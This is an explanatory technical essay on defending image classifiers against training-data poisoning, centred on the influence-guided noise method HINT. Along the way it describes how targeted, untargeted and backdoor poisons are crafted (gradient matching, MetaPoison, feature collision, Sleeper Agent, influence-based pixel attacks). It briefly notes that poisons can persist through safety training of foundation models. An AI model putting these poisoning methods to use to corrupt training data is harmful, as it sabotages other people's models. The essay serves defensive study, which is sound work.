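# Influence-Guided Training Noise as a Defence Against Data Poisoning

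## Data poisoning and the idea of defending with noise

Data poisoning is tampering with a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model fails in a way that suits the attacker. The attacker does not need access to the model, only a way to get some altered images, emails or documents into the training set, which the victim then trains on as usual. An example altered or inserted for this purpose is called a poison.

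Attackers can often get poisoned data into a training set easily. Developers gather more data from the open web and from their own users than anyone can inspect by hand. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the Open Images dataset, which has about 9 million samples. An attacker can post corrupted files online and wait for a scraper to collect them, or send them directly to a system that learns from what it receives. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes an early attack of this second kind, against the email filter SpamBayes. An attacker who pads spam with words from ordinary correspondence can make the filter mark legitimate mail as spam.

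Researchers have since begun to worry about much larger models too. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey of attacks, treats the poisoning of large language models as a separate, emerging area. Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, report that even a tiny share of poisoned data can survive the safety training of a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many uses) and carry over into later updates. They also judge most training-time defences largely ineffective against clean-label poisons, images whose labels still look right to a person because the attacker has changed only the pixels, and only slightly.

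Most researchers studying noise as a defence have tested their methods on small image classifiers, typically a network called ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of thumbnail photographs in ten classes. Whether their results carry over to language models is an open question.

### How a poison works on a model

A classifier turns an image $x$ into a probability for each possible label, using a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written together as $\theta$. For a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the loss $\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$ is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training is a search for parameters that make the average loss over all $n$ examples small:

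$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta)$$

The training program searches for parameters by gradient descent. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss, which is the direction that raises the loss fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. This gradient is an average of the gradients of single examples, so every example shifts the parameters slightly. A poisoned example does its damage by shifting them where the attacker wants.

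Sometimes the attacker wants plain damage. An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on test data in general. A targeted attack is quieter: the attacker wants the model to misclassify one chosen test image, or a few, as a chosen class, and to work normally on everything else. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, imagine a security system that classifies pictures of luggage. The attacker wants one particular bag to pass as safe, and poisons a small part of the training set with pictures that a human checker would still label correctly. The system does well on its validation data, goes into service, and fails only when that bag arrives. (Usage varies here. Wang and Luan contrast untargeted poisoning with "targeted backdoor poisoning", in which a hidden trigger sets off the error. Papers on noise defences also use "targeted" for attacks on a single unaltered image.)

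Targeted attacks need far less poison than untargeted ones. The poison ratio, $\rho$, is the share of training examples that are poisons. In *HINT*, Van, Carey and Wu (2023) set $\rho$ at 1%, or 490 images, when they tested their influence-guided defence against targeted attacks on networks trained from scratch. In their tests against untargeted attacks, $\rho$ ranged from 20% to 100%.

How the victim trains also matters. Training from scratch starts from random parameters and changes all of them. In transfer learning, the victim takes a pretrained network, keeps its lower layers fixed, and retrains only the last layer or layers. The fixed part, called the feature extractor, converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and the retrained part draws boundaries between classes in the space of those features. An attacker with a copy of the feature extractor can compute any image's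 features in advance.

That advantage shows up in the attack success rate, the share of trials in which a targeted attack produces the class the attacker chose. *MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) explicitly counts any other misclassification as a failure. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials per test on CIFAR-10. Bullseye Polytope, an attack designed for transfer learning, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's own feature extractor. Its success rate was 8.5% when the victim network had a different design and 2.33% when the victim network was trained from scratch.

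The same benchmark showed that small changes in the set-up can change such figures greatly. Feature collision, another transfer attack, succeeded 92% of the time in a setting close to the original one. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images, a routine practice, cut this to 51%. Mirroring the target image cut it to 7%. So a low success rate under a defence means little without the rate for the same attack in the same set-up with no defence.

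### The targeted attack as a two-level problem

Formally, the attacker solves one optimisation problem wrapped around another. Let $x_t$ be the target image, $y_{\text{adv}}$ the wrong class that the attacker wants for it, and $\delta_i$ the change to the pixels of training image $i$. The attacker looks for

$$\min_{\delta}\ \ell\big(x_t, y_{\text{adv}}; \theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i + \delta_i, y_i; \theta)$$

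with $\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \xi$ for every poison and $\delta_i = 0$ for every other image. The right-hand part is the victim's ordinary training, carried out on the altered images with their original labels. The left-hand part is the attacker's choice of changes, made so that the parameters which come out of that training give the target the wrong class.

The symbol $\xi$ is the attacker's noise budget, the largest change allowed to any single pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Common values are 0.031 and 0.062, which many papers write as 8 and 16 on the 0–255 scale of digital images. Under the smaller budget, a pixel of brightness 0.50 can end up anywhere between about 0.47 and 0.53. A defender who adds noise has the same kind of budget, written $\beta$. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Van and colleagues allowed the attacker a much larger budget of 0.3, nearly a third of the full range.

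Solving the two-level problem exactly is infeasible for a deep network, because the inner problem is a full training run and the attacker would have to work out how the final weights depend on every altered pixel. Practical attacks therefore use approximations.

### The attacks that defenders test against

Two of these attacks work against networks trained from scratch. In gradient matching, introduced by Geiping and colleagues, the attacker alters images so that their combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of the target under its wrong label. Training on the poisons then also pushes the target towards the wrong class. Geiping and colleagues compromised a network trained on the full ImageNet dataset by changing 0.1% of its images, with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

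MetaPoison approximates the two-level problem more directly. The attacker simulates a couple of the victim's training steps to see how changing the poisons would alter the loss on the target after those steps. The attacker repeats this over many partly trained networks so that the poisons do not depend on any one of them. Huang and colleagues used MetaPoison to poison models trained through Google's commercial AutoML service, whose workings they could not inspect.

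Feature collision and Bullseye Polytope are attacks on transfer learning. In feature collision, the attacker alters an image, the poison, so that its features nearly match the target's while its pixels stay close to the original. The retrained layer learns to assign the poison's label to that region of feature space, so it gives the target the same label. The method fails when the victim trains from scratch, because the features then keep changing. *Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) made the attack more reliable by using a group of poisons whose centre in feature space lies close to the target.

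Sleeper Agent is a backdoor attack that aims to make the model misclassify any image carrying a small patch, the trigger, which the attacker must add at test time. The poisons do not visibly contain the trigger, and the attacker crafts them by aligning gradients, much as in gradient matching. Van and colleagues left backdoor attacks to future work, so the comparison between HINT and its rivals does not cover them.

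The untargeted attacks try to make the model perform badly overall. In DeepConfuse, the attacker trains a second network to make small changes to the training images that ruin any model trained on them. Adversarial perturbations use the gradient of a model's loss with respect to the pixels. In one version, the attacker moves each image towards a class other than its own, so that features of the wrong class appear under the original label. Class-wise perturbations are the simplest of the three, because the attacker only adds a fixed random pattern to every image of a class, using a different pattern for each class. A model can then lower its training loss by learning the patterns instead of the objects, but this doesn't help it classify test images, which lack the patterns.

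### Removing suspect data or changing it

The defender does not know which examples are poisons or which image the attacker is targeting. One option is to find and remove suspect examples. Another is to keep every example but change the data or the training so that the poisons lose their effect.

EPIC is an example of removal. Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, started from the finding that some poisons contribute nothing to an attack's success, and searched for the smallest set that would still make an attack succeed. Of 500 poisons made by gradient matching, about 8% were enough when the victim trained from scratch. For Bullseye Polytope in transfer learning, around 90% were needed. An effective poison becomes isolated because its gradient moves close to the target's and away from those of other images in its class. It is also isolated from other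 effective poisons, since each starts from a different image and its gradient follows a different path.

EPIC looks for such loners. After a warm-up of several epochs (passes through the training data), and then again at regular intervals, it picks within each class a set $S$ of at most $k$ medoids, central examples chosen to keep the total distance

$$\sum_{i}\ \min_{j \in S}\ \big\|\nabla \ell_i - \nabla \ell_j\big\|_2$$

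small, where $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of example $i$. It then assigns every example to the nearest medoid. A medoid with no example but itself is isolated, and EPIC drops it from the training set. To save time, the method compares only the gradients at the input to the last layer, which capture most of the variation. Simpler filters did worse: when Yang and colleagues dropped the examples with the highest loss or the lowest confidence, they lost more clean images and still missed effective poisons. Against gradient matching on 100 poisoned datasets, EPIC cut the success rate from 45% to 1%, while test accuracy fell from 94.95% to 90.26%.

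Removing poisons from the training data assumes that they are few and unlike the rest. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could evade EPIC by crafting effective poisons that cluster together, though they expect this to take a lot of computation and weaken the attack. Untargeted attacks pose a more basic problem. If 60% of the images are poisoned, there is no clean majority to compare them with, and if all of them are, a filter has no clean images to keep.

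Researchers are therefore interested in changing the data. The attacker optimises a targeted poison's pixels to produce one particular gradient. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) found that a model's output varies unusually strongly around poisoned examples, and that effective poisons lie in small regions where training loss is sharply higher. Slightly changing such an image stops its gradient from matching the target's. The same change should do less harm to an ordinary photograph.

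Random noise does lower test accuracy, though. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues trained models on 20 datasets poisoned by gradient matching, with random noise at a scale of 32 out of 255 as the only defence. Without any defence, the attack succeeded in 75% of cases and the models reached 93.50% test accuracy. Gaussian noise, drawn from a bell curve, stopped every attack but lowered accuracy to 89.46%. Uniform noise, spread evenly between its limits, also stopped every attack and lowered accuracy only to 91.61%, so the type of noise matters even when it isn't targeted.

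The fine-tuning argument is also much weaker for class-wise patterns, because a fixed random pattern is not delicate. If thousands of images share the pattern, independent noise on each image will tend to average out and leave the pattern intact. A defence against untargeted poisoning probably needs more structured noise.

Researchers who add noise disagree about how to structure it and where to add it. Adding noise to every image is sure to reach the poisons, but it also disturbs every clean example. Adding it only to a chosen subset spares some clean data but may miss some poisons. Both approaches reduce test accuracy, and a defence that lowers it by several points may not be worthwhile for someone who is unlikely to face an attack. The evidence for most of these defences comes from experiments with known attacks, so it is unclear how well they would work against an adaptive attack, which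 is designed with knowledge of the defence. A certified defence comes with a proof that no poisoning within a stated limit can change a given prediction, but the proof requires the noise to take a particular form.

Defences also differ in the direction of the noise they add, which can be random. The main component of FRIENDS (Friendly Noise Defense) is noise in a direction that leaves the model's predictions unchanged, while the adversarial training method ATDA changes each image in the direction that makes it hardest to classify. HINT changes images in the direction that should lower the model's loss on a small set of trusted examples. It finds that direction with influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect of a change in the training data without retraining the model.

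## How influence functions estimate the effect of changing a training image

The most reliable way to find out how one training image affects a model is to change the image, retrain and compare the two models. Van and colleagues trained on 49,000 CIFAR-10 images, so testing the removal of each one would take 49,000 training runs, and testing changes to single pixels would take far more. Influence functions estimate these effects without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for linear models and small datasets, and Koh and Liang (2017) adapted them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. Their method estimates how a model's predictions would change if a training example were removed, or if its input values were slightly different. HINT uses the first kind of estimate to choose images and the second to compute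 the noise.

### Giving one image more weight

Write $z = (x, y)$ for a training image with its label, and $\hat\theta$ for the parameters at the end of training, where the average training loss is at its minimum. Now add a small extra weight $\epsilon$ to the loss on $z$ and find the new minimum:

$$\hat\theta_{\epsilon} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i;\theta) + \epsilon\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

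Every example starts with weight $1/n$, so setting $\epsilon = -1/n$ removes $z$. The influence of $z$ on the parameters is the rate of change of $\hat\theta_\epsilon$ with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon = 0$.

To find that rate, note that the gradient of a smooth loss is zero at its minimum. This holds for the old loss at $\hat\theta$ and for the new loss at $\hat\theta_\epsilon$. Call the shift between them $\Delta = \hat\theta_\epsilon - \hat\theta$. If the shift is small, the gradient of the old loss at the new parameters is about $H\Delta$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss with respect to the parameters. The added term contributes a gradient of about $\epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$. The two must cancel, so

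$$H\Delta + \epsilon\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta) \approx 0, \qquad \Delta \approx -\epsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

A defender cares about the loss on the trusted validation set, $L_{\text{val}}$, more than about the parameters themselves. A small shift $\Delta$ changes that loss by about $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}\Delta$. Substituting the shift and dividing by $\epsilon$ gives the influence score:

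$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{up,loss}}(z) = -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

A positive score means that giving $z$ more weight would raise the validation loss, so the example is harmful, while a negative score means it is helpful. Removing the example changes the validation loss by about $-\tfrac{1}{n}$ times the score. Koh and Liang's formula used the loss on a single test image. Van and colleagues replaced this with the average loss over the validation set, which works because influences are additive.

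The sign is easy to get wrong because researchers use two conventions. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), which applies influence functions to the fine-tuning of language models, uses the one given here. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) defines influence as the effect of dropping an example, which reverses the sign. Van and colleagues say their formula simulates removing an example, but with its minus sign it gives the effect of adding weight to one.

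Without $H^{-1}$, the score would only compare two gradients. An example would count as helpful if training on it moved the parameters in a direction that also lowered the validation loss. The inverse Hessian accounts for how much the other training examples limit this movement. A single example can move the parameters much further in directions where the training loss is nearly flat than in directions where it curves steeply.

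Koh and Liang showed that $H^{-1}$ matters by training logistic regression, a simple classifier with one layer of weights, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out $H^{-1}$, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful and every other image appeared harmful. With the full formula, many of the harmful images had the same label as the test image, but the model treated them as very different from it, so training on them made the model less confident of the right answer.

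### Changing the pixels

Suppose that the image stays in the training set but its pixels change from $x$ to $x + \delta$. Koh and Liang treat this as moving weight from the original image $z$ to the altered image $z_\delta = (x+\delta, y)$. Moving the full weight of $1/n$ completes the replacement. Applying the earlier result to both images and subtracting gives the shift in the parameters:

$$\Delta \approx -\frac{1}{n}\,H^{-1}\big(\nabla_\theta \ell(z_\delta;\hat\theta) - \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)\big)$$

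For a small $\delta$, the difference between the two gradients is about $[\nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)]\,\delta$. The matrix in brackets records how fast the gradient for each parameter changes as each pixel changes. The second formula is therefore the first with this matrix in the last place:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z) = -\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla_x\nabla_\theta \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

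The result is a list with one number for each pixel value, which for a colour image from CIFAR-10 means 3,072 numbers. Adding $\delta$ to the image changes the validation loss by about $\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z)\,\delta$. A positive number marks a pixel that would raise the validation loss if it were brighter. To lower the loss, the defender darkens the pixels with positive numbers and brightens those with negative ones. (Koh and Liang include the factor $1/n$ in one version of this formula and omit it in another. It changes the size of the numbers and leaves the direction alone.)

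### A worked example with three training points

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. It predicts $y$ as $\theta x$, with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(\theta x - y)^2$. The training set has two clean points, $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$, which $\theta = 1$ fits perfectly, and one poisoned point, $(1,2)$. The attacker made the poisoned point from another $(2,2)$ by changing its $x$ from 2 to 1 and keeping the label the same. The trusted validation set is the single point $(1,1)$.

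The gradient of the average training loss is $(6\theta - 7)/3$, so training ends at $\theta = 7/6$; the poison has raised the slope from 1. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$ over the three points, $(1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2$. At $\theta = 7/6$ the validation loss is 0.0139 and its gradient is $1/6$. Every influence in the example is therefore $-\tfrac{1}{6}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = -\tfrac{1}{12}$ times a derivative that depends on the training point. For upweighting, that derivative is the point's own gradient, $x(\theta x - y)$. For perturbation, it is the derivative of that gradient with respect to $x$, $2\theta x - y$.

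| Training point | Gradient | Upweighting score | Change in gradient with $x$ | Perturbation influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1), clean | 0.167 | −0.014 | 1.333 | −0.111 |
| (2,2), clean | 0.667 | −0.056 | 2.667 | −0.222 |
| (1,2), poison | −0.833 | +0.069 | 0.333 | −0.028 |

The poison is the only point with a positive upweighting score. Its score is also the largest in size, so HINT, which ranks points by size, puts it first. Its perturbation influence is negative, so raising its $x$ should lower the validation loss. Descent therefore moves $x$ from 1 back towards 2, its value before the attack.

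Retraining shows that the estimate has the right sign and is roughly the right size. Moving the poison's $x$ from 1 to 1.1 should change the validation loss by $\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-0.028)\times 0.1 = -0.00093$. Retraining with $x = 1.1$ gives $\theta = 1.159$ and an actual change of −0.00118. The estimate is about a fifth too small because the effect grows as $x$ rises, and the formula uses only the slope at $x = 1$.

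Surprisingly, the clean point $(2,2)$ has eight times the perturbation influence of the poison. Moving its $x$ from 2 to 2.1 and retraining lowers the validation loss by 0.0063, over five times as much as the same move on the poison. The move makes a correct point wrong, but it lowers the loss because a point with a larger $x$ and the same $y$ fits a lower slope, which offsets the poison's upward pull. At $x = 2.414$, $\theta$ returns to 1 and the validation loss falls to zero, even though the poison is unchanged.

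Noise that follows the influence estimate changes training examples in whichever direction lowers the validation loss fastest, which may mean distorting a clean example instead of repairing a poisoned one. This does no harm in a one-parameter model where $\theta = 1$ gives the right answer for every input, however the model reaches that value. A network with millions of parameters can improve its fit to 1,000 validation images in many ways, and two versions that classify those images identically could still classify a targeted attacker's chosen image differently.

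### How to avoid inverting the Hessian

A model with $p$ parameters has a Hessian with $p^2$ entries, and computing and inverting it takes on the order of $np^2 + p^3$ operations. For ten million parameters, the matrix would have $10^{14}$ entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it because the formulas use $H^{-1}$ only in its product with the validation gradient, which is a vector of length $p$.

Multiplying the Hessian by a vector $v$ is cheap. The program computes the gradient of the loss, takes its dot product with $v$ to get a single number, and differentiates that number with respect to the parameters. The result is $Hv$, at about the cost of an ordinary gradient. Multiplying by the inverse takes more work, and for this Koh and Liang borrowed an algorithm called LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm). Agarwal, Bullins and Hazan (2016), in *Second-Order Stochastic Optimization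 for Machine Learning in Linear Time*, had designed it to speed up training. It relies on a matrix version of the geometric series, $H^{-1} = I + (I-H) + (I-H)^2 + \dots$, which suggests a recursion:

$$r_0 = v, \qquad r_j = v + (I - H)\,r_{j-1}$$

Each step needs one Hessian-vector product, and $r_j$ approaches $H^{-1}v$. The program can save time by replacing $H$ at each step with the Hessian of one randomly drawn training example, since these Hessians average out to $H$. Koh and Liang tested this on logistic regression with 7,840 parameters and 55,000 images. Ten repeats of 5,000 steps gave accurate influence scores using 50,000 random draws, fewer than the number of images. A single repeat was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

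The series converges only if the Hessian is small enough. Agarwal and colleagues assume that no single example's Hessian exceeds the identity matrix, which is 1 when there is only one parameter. The worked example breaks this condition because $H = 2$. With $v = 1/6$, the recursion alternates between $1/6$ and $0$ and never converges. Multiplying the loss by a small constant fixes this. The point $(2,2)$ has the largest Hessian, at 4, so a factor of $1/4$ is enough. This reduces the average Hessian from 2 to 0.5, and the recursion then gives 0.167, 0.250, 0.292, 0.313 and so on, approaching 0.333. Multiplying that limit by $1/4$ gives the correct value of $H^{-1}v$, which is $1/12$, or about 0.083.

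For a neural network, nobody knows the right factor in advance, so Koh and Liang tune it until the recursion converges. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review of these methods, adds a damping term $\lambda I$ to the Hessian for stability. According to the review, LiSSA often needs thousands of steps to give accurate results.

One run of LiSSA is enough for the whole training set, because the part $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}^{\top}H^{-1}$ in both formulas does not depend on the training image $z$. The defender computes $s = H^{-1}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{val}}$ once, and the influence score of any image is then $-s\cdot\nabla_\theta\ell(z;\hat\theta)$, which takes one gradient and one dot product. In the worked example, $s$ is $1/12$ for all three points. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that LiSSA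 needs a new run for each new vector. Scoring the training set separately against each of 1,000 validation images would therefore take 1,000 runs. The defender can reduce this to one run by averaging the validation gradients first, but has to repeat the run whenever further training has changed the parameters.

The pixel formula can reuse $s$ in the same way. *Infusion* (Rosser, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) takes the dot product of a vector like $s$ with the training image's gradient and differentiates the result with respect to the pixels. This gives all the per-pixel numbers without storing the large matrix $\nabla_x\nabla_\theta\ell$.

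### What the formulas assume

The derivation sets the gradient of the training loss to zero, so it assumes that training has converged. Koh and Liang worked out what happens if training stops just short of a minimum. Retraining would then move the parameters partly because training was unfinished and partly because $z$ changed. The first movement is the same whichever example the defender changes, so comparisons between examples still hold approximately.

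The formulas also assume that the training loss has second derivatives and is strictly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. This guarantees that $H$ has an inverse. Logistic regression with a penalty on large weights meets this condition, and its influence estimates can be very good. Koh and Liang trained such a model on all ten handwritten digits and took the 500 images with the largest estimated influence on one misclassified test image. They retrained the model after removing each one separately, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. Deep networks do not meet the condition, and *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) points out that their Hessians may have no inverse.

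The third assumption is that the change is small. Removing one example out of 55,000 is usually a small change, but removing one of the three in the worked example is not. The formula predicts that removing $(2,2)$ will add 0.019 to the validation loss. Retraining without it gives $\theta = 1.5$ and adds 0.111, six times as much. The formula underestimates the increase partly because it keeps the Hessian fixed, although $(2,2)$ supplies two thirds of it. Removing the point shrinks the Hessian, so the parameter moves further than the formula predicts.

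Rubinstein and Hopkins correct for this by dividing the estimated shift in the parameters by $1 - h$. Here $h$ is the example's leverage, which in a one-parameter model is simply its share of the Hessian. For $(2,2)$ the correction triples the estimated shift from $1/9$ to $1/3$, exactly what retraining gives. (The rest of the error comes from treating the curved validation loss as a straight line.)

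The correction matters for finding poisons because leverage differs between examples and can change their ranking. Removing the poison actually lowers the validation loss by 0.014, while removing the clean point $(2,2)$ raises it by 0.111. A ranking by the size of the real effect would put $(2,2)$ first and the poison second. The poison leads the table only because the estimate for $(2,2)$ is so far off. However, the poison's influence is still positive when measured by retraining, which distinguishes it from both clean points.

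Using only three points exaggerates the problem, but Rubinstein and Hopkins found the same underestimation in logistic regression on image, text and audio datasets, particularly where the number of parameters was close to or above the number of examples. In one test, they added a mislabelled image to a set of truck and automobile images, estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image, and compared the estimate with the actual change. The standard formula tended to underestimate the change, and the corrected one came much closer.

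Changing an image's pixels is a smaller change than removing the image, since the image stays in the training set. Koh and Liang note that the formula with two separate gradients works for a $\delta$ of any size. Only the per-pixel version, which a defender uses to choose what noise to add, needs $\delta$ to be small. It also covers only one image at a time, so someone who changes thousands of images at once has to add up the separate estimates and ignore how the changes interact.

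### The attack that the defence reverses

Koh and Liang used the pixel formula to attack a model. They froze all but the top layer of Inception v3, a large pretrained image network, and trained that layer to tell dogs from fish on 1,800 images. The model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 images, they looked for a change to the training data that would make the model misclassify it.

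They began with an unaltered training image and moved every pixel a small step in the direction that the formula predicted would raise the loss on the test image. They did this for 100 steps, retraining the top layer after each one. Altering one training image was enough to flip the prediction for 335 of the 591 test images, or 57%. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one of the test images.

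Koh and Liang made the changes invisible by keeping every pixel so close to its original value that it rounded to the same 8-bit number. This limits the attack in practice, because saving the altered image as an ordinary 8-bit file would erase the changes. The altered images moved less than 1% of the typical distance between an image and the centre of its class when measured in pixels, but about the full distance when measured in the network's features.

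The set-up suited influence functions unusually well because the lower layers were frozen, which left only a logistic regression to train. Goldblum and colleagues class the attack among early methods that need an exact solution to the victim's training problem. Rosser and colleagues have since tried the idea on a small network with no frozen layers. They altered 100 of 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and retrained for one epoch. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials. The share of trials in which the model predicted that class rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because one target class in ten was the image's own. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect, so the result depended on the direction of the change. The attack's effect generally shrank when they retrained for longer.

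HINT uses the same formula with the opposite sign. Let $\Pi$ stand for the step that brings a change back within its permitted limits, and let $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ be step sizes. The attacker and the defender then update the change to a training image as follows:

$$\text{attack:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z, z_{\text{test}})\big)$$

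$$\text{defence:}\quad \delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta - \gamma\,\mathcal{I}_{\text{pert,loss}}(z, D_{\text{val}})\big)$$

In the worked example, the defender raises the poison's $x$ from 1 to 1.1 and lowers the validation loss. An attacker using the same formula would lower $x$ to 0.9, which raises the loss by 0.0006. The defence also drops the sign function, so it changes pixels in proportion to their influence, while the attack changes every pixel by the same amount.

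The two updates also change the loss on different images. Koh and Liang usually targeted one known test image, but they also tried a group. By changing a single training image to raise the average loss over 30 photographs of one dog, they flipped the predictions for 16 of them. The defender does not know the target and so lowers the average loss over the validation set. This protects the target only to the extent that the model treats it like the validation images.

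## The case for noise guided by influence

A targeted attacker looks for small changes to training images that will make the trained model misclassify one picture. Van and colleagues give the defender a problem of the same shape:

$$\min_{\delta}\ L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta(\delta)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta(\delta) = \arg\min_{\theta}\ L\big(\hat D_{\text{trn}}; \theta\big) \quad \text{and} \quad \|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \beta$$

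Here $\hat D_{\text{trn}}$ is the training set after the defender has added noise $\delta_i$ to some of the images. The defender chooses the noise to minimize the trained model's loss on the trusted validation set without changing any pixel by more than $\beta$.

HINT is appealing largely because its objective, the validation loss, roughly measures what a defender cares about, which is how well the model works on clean data despite the poison. With FRIENDS or ATDA, the defender chooses noise by its effect on the model's predictions for the training images and hopes that this also makes the model resist poison. HINT's objective also doesn't refer to the poisons, so the defender doesn't have to assume that they are rare, as filtering requires, or guess which attack produced them. However, the defender does need a set of images known to be clean.

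Solving the problem exactly would take a full training run for every candidate noise. The influence formula replaces those runs with an estimate. Write $\mathcal{I}_i$ for the list of per-pixel influences of image $i$ on the validation loss, and suppose that the defender sets $\delta_i = -\gamma\,\mathcal{I}_i$ for every image in a chosen set $D_s$. Adding up the estimates for the separate images gives a predicted change in the validation loss of

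$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in D_s} \mathcal{I}_i\,\delta_i \;=\; -\frac{\gamma}{n}\sum_{i \in D_s} \|\mathcal{I}_i\|_2^2$$

This can't be positive, so if the linear estimate holds, every such step helps or does nothing, whatever the attacker did to the images. The case for HINT depends on how well the estimate holds in a real network, and the evidence for that is mostly experimental.

### The algorithm

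HINT adds a warm-up, one selection of images and a few rounds of noise to ordinary training, along with a trusted set that guides the selection and the noise.

1. Train on the data as they came for a few warm-up epochs, so that the influence scores do not come from a nearly random network.
2. Compute the influence score of every training image on the validation loss.
3. Rank the images by the absolute size of their scores and put the top share $r$ into $D_s$. This set stays fixed for the rest of training.
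4. At each scheduled epoch, compute the per-pixel influences of every image in $D_s$, using the current model and the image with its current noise, and update the noise: $\delta_i \leftarrow \Pi_\beta\big(\delta_i - \gamma\,\mathcal{I}_i\big)$.
5. Add $\delta_i$ to the original image, clip any pixel that has left the valid range, keep the label, and train on the mixture of changed and unchanged images until the next scheduled epoch.

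On CIFAR-10, Van and colleagues trained for 80 epochs and updated the noise at epochs 5, 15 and 40. On MNIST they trained for 30 epochs and updated it at epochs 5 and 15. They set $\beta = 0.062$ and $\gamma = 0.1$ throughout, and $r = 0.5$ in the main experiments.

The projection $\Pi_\beta$ limits each pixel's total change to between $-0.062$ and $0.062$. For example, a pixel with brightness 0.50 and an influence of $+0.3$ at all three updates darkens by 0.03 at each of the first two. The third would bring the total to 0.09, so the projection limits it to 0.062 and the pixel ends up at 0.438. A pixel that started at 0.02 would fall below zero, and clipping would set it to zero.

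HINT first selects images by how much their presence affects the validation loss, then changes them in proportion to how much a change in their pixels would affect it. These are different quantities, and neither is a test for poison. In the three-point example from the previous section, HINT with $r = 1/3$ would change only the poison, moving its $x$ from 1 to 1.0028 in the first update. With $r = 2/3$ it would also change the clean point $(2,2)$, by eight times as much.

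The first noise update comes at epoch 5, so the warm-up lasts at most four epochs. HINT therefore chooses its images using a network that has completed at most 5% of its training on CIFAR-10, or at most about 13% on MNIST, although the influence formula assumes a network at the end of training. The same researchers later wrote that influence scores normally require a fully trained model, but that they had found a few epochs of warm-up sufficient. The problem affects the noise less because HINT recomputes it twice more on CIFAR-10.

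Van and colleagues also simplify the influence calculation by using only the weights of the network's top layers. If that means the final layer alone, it covers about 5,000 of the roughly 11 million parameters in ResNet-18. The pixel derivative still runs through the whole network, since a pixel affects the last layer only through the layers below it. With those lower layers held fixed, the last layer is a logistic regression, for which influence estimates work well. In transfer learning, where the victim retrains only the top layers, the calculation includes every weight that training will change, but when the victim trains from scratch, it ignores the altered images' effect on the lower layers.

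The stated running time of the whole procedure is $O\big(Tp(nd + m) + n\log n\big)$, where $T$ is the number of epochs, $p$ the number of parameters, $n$ the number of training images, $d$ the number of input values per image and $m$ the total number of LiSSA steps. The $n \log n$ term is for sorting the scores. In practice, HINT took about 50% longer than undefended training. The bound is much looser, since the factor $d$ alone would make HINT thousands of times slower than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072. It assumes that noise is computed in all $T$ epochs, although HINT computes it in only three, and it counts each pixel separately, although one backward pass gives all the per-pixel numbers.

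The example commands on Van and colleagues' code page leave a few settings in doubt. The MNIST command has a single noise update at epoch 9, which matches neither of the epochs in the paper. The command for training on CIFAR-10 from scratch includes an option called "no_sign", which the transfer learning command omits. If the option does what its name suggests, the transfer runs used only the sign of each influence. Every pixel with a non-zero influence would then move by 0.1 at the first update, and the projection would cut that to the limit of 0.062. This noise would ignore the size of each influence, whereas the update in the paper is proportional to it, so anyone repeating the transfer experiments would need to know which version produced the results.

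### Why the noise might counter poison

Van and colleagues call a pixel harmful if its influence is positive and helpful if its influence is negative, so in their account, moving against the influence weakens the harmful pixels and strengthens the helpful ones. Because influential pixels tend to lie next to each other, the noise forms patches instead of spreading evenly across the image.

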